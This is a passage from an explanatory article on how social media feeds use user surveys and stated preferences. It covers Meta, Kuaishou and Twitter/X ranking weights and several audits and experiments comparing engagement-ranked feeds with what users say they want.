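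The drops in complaints are much larger and more certain. They suggest people were seeing fewer videos they actively disliked. Negative feedback was also one of the inputs to the model that predicted survey answers, so the model may have worked partly by demoting videos that were similar to ones people had already complained about. Facebook's dislike model did this without a survey.

The researchers did not report survey answers from the test, so there is no direct evidence that viewers found the videos more worthwhile. On Reels, by contrast, Meta could show that ratings improved. The table also lists only statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell which other measures the team checked and found unchanged.

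### The limits of survey answers

Every system of this kind has very few survey answers to learn from. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks about roughly 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). It therefore gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

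People who answer the surveys may differ from those who don't, so Meta weights the answers, and Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted for age, region, activity and time on the platform. Like the correction that Christakopoulou and colleagues tested at Google, these adjustments can't remove bias from differences that the data doesn't capture.

Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched a video for at least seven seconds or reached its halfway point, because it wants the answers to reflect a real viewing experience. This adds a bias of its own, since people who swipe away after two seconds are never asked, and they are probably among the least satisfied. *USM* (2024), which describes surveys in TikTok's feed, focuses on such negative experiences because ordinary ranking systems have much more positive feedback than negative to learn from.

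#### Keeping rare answers from getting lost

If engineers mix the survey answers into the rest of the training data, thousands of clicks and views outweigh each answer. Meta avoids this by training a separate small model. Li and colleagues instead added a small set of parameters to the lower layers of Kuaishou's main model, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and let only the survey answers change them. The main model can use the output of these parameters, and a separate part of the network learns to predict the answers.

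A further step brings the main model's ranking closer to those predictions. Training compares a video that satisfied viewers with one that did not, and pushes the main model to rank the first higher. The three goals are combined in one sum, which the system tries to make as small as possible:

```
total loss = loss on behaviour + λ1 × loss on survey answers + λ2 × loss on alignment
```

Only the main model's score decides what people see. At Meta, engineers can look up how much the survey term added to a video's score. At Kuaishou, the survey's influence is spread through the network, so measuring it requires training a version without the survey and comparing the two.

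#### Wording and scales

A survey-trained feed also depends on which question users are asked. The three surveys in *Retentive Relevance* appeared on the same feed in the same months, yet only one predicted who would return. Their answers also differ by subject. A clip about a favourite singer can match someone's interests without being worth their time, so a platform that ranks by Interest Matching may show more celebrity clips than one that ranks by Worth Your Time, even though both follow users' survey answers.

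Answers can also bunch at the top of the scale, as workshop participants said of "worth your time". This may be less of a problem for the interest question, since only about 39% of the rated videos counted as matches. However, if Meta treated only the highest answer as a yes, the rest could still be bunched just below it. Turning the scale into yes and no simplifies the model's task but doesn't solve the problem, because the model can no longer learn to tell a good match from an excellent one.

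#### What a correlation of 0.2 can do

The unnamed platform that reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers was describing a weak model. How weak depends on the task. Suppose that predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, and the model has to pick the better of two videos for a particular person. It will be right this often:

```
1/2 + arcsin(0.2) / π ≈ 0.56
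```

That is hardly better than tossing a coin, but a feed chooses from many videos. The top prediction out of 100 is on average about 2.5 SD above the mean, so the actual answer for that video will be about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 SD above the mean. This would be a substantial gain over a random video. In practice the gain is smaller, because earlier stages have already removed many of the worst candidates and the survey prediction is only one of the terms in the score.

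The average also hides differences between topics. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics. A model that is good on average may be poor on the topics where a platform most needs it, unless the company collects more survey answers about them.

### Benefit or retention?

Bakhshi and colleagues judged their survey by how well it predicted behaviour, although surveys are supposed to capture what behaviour can't show. If a company tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits, its measure of user value may end up being a second measure of retention.

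When people say how likely they are to return, they are predicting their behavior, which doesn't necessarily mean they approve of it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. Someone who wants to stop watching late at night, but knows from experience that they won't, should truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to come back.

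Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has suggested a question that separates the two. In Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, two Pinterest employees quote his comparison of engagement ranking to a car crash that people can't look away from. He argued that if people are asked afterwards whether they want to see another, the vast majority will say no. Like Retentive Relevance, his question is about the future, but it concerns what people want rather than what they expect to do. Social Media Today noted that Pinterest has used surveys to improve its recommendations.

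There is some evidence that the answers to Retentive Relevance reflect more than habit. They had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time, which is high for two single questions, and ranking by them reduced complaints. The link with Worth Your Time was especially strong for learning and do-it-yourself videos, even though someone who has used a guide to fix their bicycle might have no reason to return. It was weakest for subjects such as celebrities and fashion, so ranking by the intention to return is most likely to favour videos there that people don't consider worth their time.

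Li and colleagues validated Kuaishou's survey in a similar way, by showing that people engaged more than usual with videos they said they were satisfied with, and less with videos they were dissatisfied with. This suggests that people don't answer at random. But, as with Netflix's thumbs, it doesn't show that the answers add information beyond what behaviour already provides. A company that accepts only surveys that match behaviour will tend to reject the ones that would add the most information.

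#### Prediction is a poor test of a survey

Meta's two studies seem to have conflicting results on the interest question. In *Retentive Relevance*, adding the question to the model did not significantly improve the prediction of next-day retention. But Meta reports that ranking Reels by answers to the same question raised retention.

Both results can be true. The prediction test measures whether one answer about one video helps forecast what a person will do the next day. A single poor match is little help, since people see many videos a day. Ranking by interest affects all of those videos, and small improvements in each could together make people more likely to return. The two studies may also define retention differently, and ranking on the survey answers might affect it over weeks instead of overnight.

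The prediction test also can't detect effects as small as those ranking changes usually have. Its margin of error was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while Retentive Relevance changed sessions by 0.030% in its A/B test. If Interest Matching or Worth Your Time had an effect ten times as large, the test could still have missed it. Even a five-point gain in predicting retention led to just one extra visit per year for a heavy user. How well a question predicts return visits is therefore a bad guide to how much ranking a feed by that question will increase them.

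Kuaishou had similar results with a survey question that doesn't mention returning, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day A/B test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Kuaishou's measure of retention over seven days rose by about 0.04%. This is close to the 0.030% gain in sessions from Retentive Relevance, although the measures and platforms differ too much for an exact comparison. A company may therefore be able to increase retention without asking people about returning.

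When Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, they knew of no clear public proof that ranking by surveys improved retention. Several platforms had told them privately that some of their survey models were associated with higher retention and others were not. The public evidence that now exists in favour comes from systems that the companies had reason to launch. A survey that made people happier but the platform less popular would probably never have led to a product or a paper. Facebook weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts because the demotion made the platform less popular, and the public learned of this only from a leak.

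A better test would rank one group's feed by Retentive Relevance and another's by Worth Your Time, giving the two signals equal weight. The company would then ask both groups all three questions, and a week later ask whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the first group returned more often but was less glad, the objection would be right. Nobody has published such a comparison, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test can't establish longer-run value to users.

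Since October 2026, Facebook users have also been able to steer their Feed and Reels by writing prompts, in their own words, about what they want to see, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Meta can't choose these prompts by how well they predict return visits, but it still decides how much they affect the ranking. Few people have used such controls in the past.

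## Twitter/X: what users said about the posts its algorithm chose

Meta and Kuaishou chose their own survey questions and decided which results to publish. At Twitter, renamed X in 2023, outside researchers surveyed users without the company's help. They asked each user about posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts from their chronological timeline. A few weeks later Twitter published its ranking code, so readers can compare what the company counted with what users said.

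### What the ranking code counted

The score in the published code combined ten predictions about what a user would do with a post. According to Milli and colleagues, who ran the survey, these included retweeting the post, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, interprets the weights as making a retweet worth two likes and a reply worth 27 retweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists different weights, 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, probably because Twitter had changed the file in between. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

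These weights can favour posts that people dislike. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's joke and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a stranger's insult to the party the user votes for, the chances are 1% and 3%. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

```
joke:    0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12
insult:  0.5 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03  ≈ 0.41
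```

The insult ranks first because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. When Twitter released the code, Jeff Allen, who co-wrote the workshop paper on ranking signals, said it was very similar to Facebook's MSI.

The formula also gave a large negative weight to the chance that a user would click "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised this because it let people improve their feeds through feedback. It also praised Twitter's apparent decision not to predict whether people would pause over a post while scrolling, since people stare at trashy content they would never share. That decision seems to conflict with the two-minute prediction that Milli and colleagues mention, but both descriptions are right if the prediction covered only people who had opened the conversation under a post.

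Musk has described the company's aim differently, as maximizing "unregretted user-seconds". Taken literally, this is the time people spend on the platform and don't later regret, which resembles YouTube's valued watchtime. None of the reported predictions in Twitter's formula was about regret. The closest was the chance of a "not interested" click, but someone can regret an hour of scrolling without objecting to any single post.

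### Inferring value from a rare click

Before Musk bought the company, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used Twitter data to try to infer how much users valued posts from their behaviour. They treated value as a hidden variable that affects everything a user does with a post, from opening it to sharing it. To help interpret these behaviours, they needed one whose meaning was clear, and they chose clicking "see less often". Few users click it, but a click almost certainly means that the user did not value the post.

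A simplified version of the reasoning needs two assumptions. People click "see less often" only on posts they don't value, and among those posts the click is equally likely whatever else they did. Then:

```
P(not valued | behaviour) = P(see less often | behaviour) / P(see less often | not valued)
```

Suppose people click "see less often" on 100 of every 100,000 posts they don't value. If they click it on 40 of every 100,000 posts they open, then 40% of the posts they open are ones they don't value. If they click it on 5 of every 100,000 posts they retweet, the share is only 5%. A platform could therefore give retweets more credit than opens without guessing the weights or surveying anyone.

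The second assumption is the weak one, because someone who has just written a furious reply may be more likely than others to look for the "see less often" button. If so, the formula would exaggerate how often people reply to posts they don't value. Researchers also have to estimate or assume the rate in the denominator, because they can't directly observe which posts people value. If the few people who use the button differ from everyone else, the model learns mostly from their tastes. A survey avoids some of these problems by asking users about posts they would never have used the button on.

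### Asking 806 users about their own timelines

Milli and colleagues ran their survey from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited adults in the United States through CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do online tasks for pay. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, follow at least 50 accounts and install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and hid the page so they couldn't read the posts yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements.

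Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts from each timeline appeared in both, so a typical participant rated about 18 different posts. The survey took roughly half an hour, and participants were paid $10. People could take part up to four times, and the 806 participants completed the survey 1,730 times. The researchers averaged each person's results first so that repeat participants did not count for more.

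For every post, participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. If they considered it political, they also judged how far left or right it leaned, whether it was hostile to people on the other side, and whether it changed their view of either side. To measure stated preference, the survey asked whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" this one when using Twitter, with yes, no and indifferent as the possible answers.

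These were the differences between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones:

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
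| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timelines. Readers reported that the algorithm's posts made them feel more of all four emotions measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected these posts to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests its algorithms for their effect on retention and that people return to what makes them feel good.

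The SD in the table measures how much people's average answers about their chronological timelines varied. An average over ten posts varies less than a single answer, so a difference looks larger in these units than in SDs of single answers. The rise of 0.06 SD in wanted posts is therefore very small. If people's averages had an SD of 0.4 (an invented figure) on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the rise would be 0.024 points, or one "yes" in place of one "indifferent" for every 42 posts. The rise is also the least certain result in the table. If there were no true difference, one at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

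Twitter's own experiments, including its long-running chronological holdout, had found that the algorithm substantially affected how much people used the platform. The gap between that effect and the tiny gain in ratings is the main evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge on Twitter. Users still rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall, so the gap doesn't show that they preferred the chronological timeline. The chronological timeline is also a demanding baseline, because it consists entirely of posts from accounts that people chose to follow.

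For political posts, however, the algorithm did worse than simply showing the newest ones, though this result covers only participants who had a political post in both timelines. If users liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones but liked its posts overall slightly more, they probably preferred its other posts, or it showed them less politics. A platform might therefore improve satisfaction by changing only how it ranks political posts. Facebook made a similar change when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts.

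### A timeline rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random. If a post replied to or quoted another, the pair got the average of the two scores.

For example, a person might say yes to seven of 18 posts, no to five, and be indifferent to the other six. The new timeline would then contain the seven posts they wanted and three picked at random from the six they were indifferent to, but none of the five they didn't want.

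This timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan and hostile. Some of the improvement in readers' feelings was almost inevitable, because the same people said in the same sitting whether a post made them angry and whether they wanted more like it. The findings about the posts themselves are more reliable, since the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts and got similar results.

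The reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because fewer posts attacked the reader's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the algorithm's.

Posts from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of the political posts the algorithm chose, compared with 11% in the chronological timelines. Users may have disliked many of the unwanted posts because they came from the other side, and ranking by stated preference removes such posts whether they are abusive or polite. Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism toward people's own racial or religious group.

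The pool of posts may explain part of this. About half of it came from an algorithm that favoured angry posts, so it probably contained few polite posts from opponents that a reader might have accepted. A real platform could search thousands of candidates for such posts, but it would have to predict most of its users' answers, whereas the researchers ranked posts by what each person had said about them.

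The researchers built the stated-preference timeline from posts people had already rated, as an exploratory analysis outside their registered plan. Nobody used it as a feed, so the study can't show whether people would have read more or less of it, or how satisfied they would have been after a month.

#### Breaking ties against hostile posts

Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favor of posts that weren't hostile to their author's political opponents. In the example above, suppose two of the six posts the reader was indifferent to are hostile. Choosing three of the six at random would include one hostile post on average, while the variant would include none. The variant showed far fewer hostile posts than either the algorithm's timeline or the chronological one, without showing readers more posts from their own side.

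The average rating stays the same because the variant only swaps posts that the person scored equally. That average could hide a loss to users when hostile posts are removed, since the ties exist partly because the scale had only three answers. Someone who says yes to both a recipe and an attack on a politician may want one much more than the other, and a ten-point scale would have shown the difference. With finer ratings there would be fewer ties to break, and removing the same number of hostile posts could mean overruling what some people want.

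### How much the audit can support

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Among participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a large 2020 national election survey. People willing to install a stranger's browser extension may also differ from other users. These differences matter more for the size of the effects than for their direction, because the main political effects appeared among both left- and right-leaning users. However, the improvement in users' views of their own side was not statistically significant for those on the left.

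Answering the same questions about some 20 posts is tiring, and tired people answer carelessly. To catch careless answers, the researchers included test posts with an obvious political leaning and discarded about 15% of completed surveys because the person had misjudged the leaning of one. The posts appeared in random order, so fatigue affected both timelines equally. Any remaining careless answers would mostly shrink the measured difference between the timelines, so the true effects may be somewhat larger than reported.

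Participants also had to rate every post, whereas people using Twitter scroll past most of what they see. A post that someone would have ignored therefore counts in the survey as much as one that would have upset them. Limiting the analysis to the first five posts of each timeline gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because participants still had to read posts they might have skipped.

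The survey's timing is also a problem, because it covered two and a half weeks of upheaval at the company. Milli and colleagues cite a report from that period, which Musk denied, that Twitter had built a special system to show everyone his posts first. Twitter released the ranking code only after the survey, so the weights in it may not be exactly those that produced the timelines.

Like the experiments with chronological feeds, the survey can't measure how much the algorithm encourages people to post more of what it promotes. The algorithm also introduces people to accounts that they then follow. Both effects would make the two timelines more alike and cause the survey to understate the algorithm's influence.

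The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that the algorithm has lasting effects. Turning it on shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction, for instance on the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Turning it off had no comparable effect in the other direction, according to Science Media Centre Spain's summary, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This pattern would occur if people kept following the accounts they found through the algorithm. A chronological timeline collected from a long-time user is therefore only partly free of the algorithm's influence.

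Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) also found, at about the same time, that the algorithm selects more emotional posts. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which also compared the two timelines of real users, found that the algorithm's timeline contained less news, but of higher quality. These results are compatible because an angry post from an ordinary user doesn't lower the quality of the news articles in a feed.

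### Replies to posts people object to

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation for why the algorithm picks posts that people say they don't want. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X and compared the posts in each person's feeds with that person's values. A browser extension collected the posts from the algorithmic For You feed and from the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

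Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values. Stanford University (2026) reported that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers wrote in Stuff that it was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

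The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. People mostly like posts that fit their values, but they often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, but the algorithm gave them far more influence than likes. Someone who argues with posts about immigration is therefore shown more of them. This fits the weights in the 2023 code, where one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

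The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Press reports, including 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), called the reason unclear. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers said that Democrats objected more than Republicans to the posts they replied to, so their replies led the algorithm to show them more posts they disagreed with.

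Alternatively, X may simply have had more conservative posts to recommend. A feed full of posts about tradition and order will match the values of most Republicans better than those of most Democrats, even if the algorithm ignores replies. Comparing people within the same party could help distinguish the two explanations. If replies cause the mismatch, it should be much smaller for Democrats who rarely reply than for those who often argue in replies, whereas if the supply of posts causes it, it should be about the same for both groups.

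A post can clash with a user's values without leaving the user dissatisfied. The questionnaire asked people what mattered to them in life, and someone who cares about tolerance may want to know what intolerant people are saying. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how the feed works than about what users want from it. Milli and colleagues asked users directly what they wanted, and their result for political posts is consistent with this study's findings.

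#### X's response

Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, replied in August 2026 that the finding was no longer true. He agreed that the algorithm's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. He said that in July X had given that prediction "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, which had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

The change looks smaller in the published code. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X released in August, a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5. X adds 15 if the post is original and its author and the user follow each other, which brings the weight to 20, four times the usual. The increase applies only to the reply term of the score.

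The change moves friends' posts above a stranger's provocative post without lowering that post's score. It should therefore help people whose friends post a lot and do little for people who follow mostly celebrities and news accounts. X has not published the measurements behind Bier's figure, and nobody has repeated either survey since the change.

### Does X's current code contain a survey term?

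X has kept updating its public code. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes a release from around the start of December 2026. Peter Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. Together with the account of the August code, his post gives these weights:

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
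| Copying the link to a post | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

The large weights belong mostly to rare actions. In December, a 5% chance of a like added 0.05 × 0.708 ≈ 0.035 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance that the user would click "not interested" subtracted about 0.056. This gave users' objections real influence over the feed, provided the model could predict them. The weight on "not interested" rose by 29% between August and December, but the weight on likes rose by 42%, so objections counted slightly less relative to likes.

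Neither account lists a predicted survey response among the weighted terms. JOPR counts about sixty predictions and describes them all as actions or viewing times, such as replying, sharing a post in a private message or watching a video. Mick's list is incomplete, and both accounts are outsiders' readings made with AI help, so either could omit a survey term. The August code does put a survey in the feed's twelfth slot when there is one to show. X may use the answers to judge its experiments rather than to rank posts, as Facebook did with its questions about overall satisfaction.

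The newest additions are meant to identify unwanted posts from behaviour and content. X now labels posts written to attract replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force. Another rule, which X has written but not switched on, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes or unusually many clicks on links. X calls this pattern "negativity". The rule treats a high ratio of reposts to likes as a sign that people are sharing a post without enjoying it, which may be true of an insult but could also be true of a useful post such as a flood warning. Surveying users about a sample of these posts would show how often the rule is wrong.

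In October, Musk announced two further changes meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Most of the terms Mick lists from the later release are still predictions of what users will do.

X has also considered letting people state their preferences directly. In June 2026 Bier showed a prototype in which a user describes the feed they want to Grok, X's chatbot, and gets a set of sliders for topics such as science, gaming and sports. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reported that Bier doubted people could express what they want from an algorithm through such controls. The 2023 survey gives his doubt some support. Its participants objected to the particular political posts the algorithm chose, and a slider for the amount of politics can't filter out angry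 posts while keeping civil ones.

Letting users set their values with sliders might do better. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which shares some authors with the study of X's feed, tested a system that let people choose how much weight to give each of Schwartz's values and re-ranked their posts to match. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected the values they chose, and these feeds differed substantially from the ones ranked by engagement.

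## Experiments that rank feeds by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues only simulated the timeline they rebuilt from users' answers, so nobody scrolled through it. Meta and Kuaishou tested survey signals on live feeds, but added them to rankings that still relied mostly on predicted behaviour. Other researchers have built their own rankings and observed how people responded.

### Actual and ideal preferences

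People sometimes want to read celebrity gossip but wish they wanted to read something else. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender based on what people actually want and another based on what they ideally want. They first had 898 people rate 52 posts about news articles on two 100-point scales, one for how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read the article and one for how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. Participants also said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's answers about the other 42.

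In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered questions about the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Each person was randomly assigned to get the article that the "actual" model predicted they would most actually want, the article that the "ideal" model predicted they would most ideally want, or any of the ten. The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

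| Measure | Actual | Ideal | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

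People answered on seven-point scales, except for the first row and the payments. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

People enjoyed the ideal article less but felt better off for having read it. Netflix had left open whether people give high ratings to worthy titles because they admire them or because they want to have watched them. The benefit here was personal, which favours the second explanation. But the felt benefit was about four times as large as the rise in people's willingness to use the service again, so a company that judged the two recommenders by intended return visits would have seen little reason to prefer the ideal one.

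The 12-point loss of readers is a poor guide to what a platform would lose, because the researchers told participants that they had to read either the recommended article or a random one from the ten. Of the people with an ideal recommendation, 60% chose the random article. On a real feed, they could have scrolled on or closed the app.

The "actual" recommender was also weaker than a real engagement ranking. It learned from what people said they actually wanted, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the first group, the actual model's picks scored only 4 points higher on actual preference than the ideal model's picks, which scored 15 points higher on ideal preference. Switching to the ideal model therefore meant giving up little of what people actually wanted. A platform with years of click data could find much more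 tempting articles, and giving those up would probably reduce engagement more.

The researchers had also chosen the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, and many posts in an ordinary feed would show no such conflict. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, so the ratings include people who would normally have skipped it. This does not seem to explain the result, because the benefits were similar for those who had chosen to read the article and those who had not. But some of the benefit would be lost on a real feed, because only people who open an article can benefit from it.

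### Quick choices and slow choices

Most platforms have far more data on people's choices than on their ideals. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied whether it matters how quickly people make those choices. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more in snap decisions than in careful ones. A ranking that learns from snap decisions should then favour each user's own group more than the user would on reflection. The researchers express this as a formula for the chance of a click:

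```
P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),   where z = u × (1 − b × g)
```

Here u is the item's value to the user, g is 1 if the item comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the user's own, and b is the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for quick ones. An item from another group with u = 1 gets a click 71% of the time when people choose slowly and 65% when they choose quickly. An item from the user's own group with u = 0.8 gets a click 69% of the time either way. The own-group item therefore ranks second if the system learns from slow choices and first if it learns from quick ones.

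The formula works only for items that people are more likely than not to click. When the chance of a click is below 50%, u is negative, and the same bias would raise that chance. Few posts in a feed reach 50%, so subtracting a fixed penalty from u would describe feeds better. The main idea still holds.

#### The film experiments

Agan and colleagues tested the idea on 981 people, who each picked four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers attached the strangers' names to real reviews at random, which randomized whether a film seemed to come from someone of the participant's own race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a slow clock.

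People picked about 18% of the films recommended by members of other groups. When the recommender's name was from their own group, this share rose by 1.4 percentage points without time pressure and by 3.1 points with it. The researchers trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for people whose choices they had left out of the training data. The model trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, and the other model placed them about one position higher.

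A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less convincing result. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant. Yet models trained on these choices ranked the men's own group 1.9 and 3.3 positions higher, respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many choices, which removes noise and reveals a bias too small to see in the choices themselves. But a model can also turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent difference in rankings, so the rankings are weaker evidence than the choices, which showed no extra bias under time pressure.

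A larger repeat could settle the matter. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two experiments with 1,600 white men each, giving the hurried group five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other. The researchers estimated that each could detect a difference of 2.1 points between hurried and unhurried people. The earlier experiment found a difference of 1.7 points with far fewer participants, so it was probably too small to establish that the difference was real. The researchers had posted no results as of their last update to the registration in July 2025.

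#### The Facebook audit

Agan and colleagues also looked for the bias on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens on video calls and rate any posts by people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 positions higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 positions among 200 users.

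The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know, the list of suggested friends, which users said they approach more deliberately. This fits the theory, but the two systems differ in many other ways. The ratings also differed, because for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to add them.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on:

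| Ten posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Most wanted, according to the user | 44.7% |
| First in the News Feed | 50.5% |
| Most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

The figures suggest that ranking the same posts by stated preference would have cut the own-group share of the top ten by about six percentage points, though nobody re-ranked these feeds. The feed may also worsen users' own bias. In a third film experiment, people who chose from a list ranked by hurried choices picked more own-group recommendations than people who chose from a randomly ordered list.

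Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small survey. A platform would ask some users how much they want certain posts, identify the kinds of posts where their answers differ from their clicks, and adjust the scores of similar posts. The platform would not need to know anyone's race or religion.

#### Why Twitter users favoured their political allies

On Facebook, people's answers were more politically even-handed than their feeds. Stated preferences seemed to work in the opposite direction on Twitter, where the timeline that Milli and colleagues simulated from them contained fewer posts by the reader's political opponents.

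Both results make sense if asking people what they want offsets some of the effect of their impulses. On Facebook, people react most readily to friends who are like them, so ranking by engagement moves those friends up. On Twitter, people often reply to opponents who annoy them, so the algorithm's large weight on replies probably promoted posts that users said they did not want. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the tilt toward the user's own group on Facebook and toward the opposing group on Twitter.

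The groups also differ in that few people, after thinking about it, would say they want to see less of a friend because of the friend's race, while many would still see nothing wrong with avoiding posts from the other party. Some people may also have hidden a racial preference from the interviewer. Agan and colleagues consider this unlikely because the participants did not know what the study was about. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess, none mentioned race.

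Finally, the Facebook posts came from friends, while many of the Twitter posts came from strangers picked by an algorithm. Asking Facebook users about posts by friends who support the other party would help show whether the platform or the kind of group matters more. Until someone does, there is no good reason to expect a feed ranked by stated preference to be more or less tribal than one ranked by engagement. The difference probably depends on what the engagement ranking was promoting.

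### Can people describe the feed they want?

Rating single posts is easy but slow. A platform could learn more from a general description of what someone wants, but people may not be able to give one. The commentary *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) cites decades of research showing that people often can't explain their preferences, much as they can tell that one plate of nachos is better without knowing how they decided. It recommends adding stated preferences to behavioural data instead of replacing one with the other.

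#### Sliders for values

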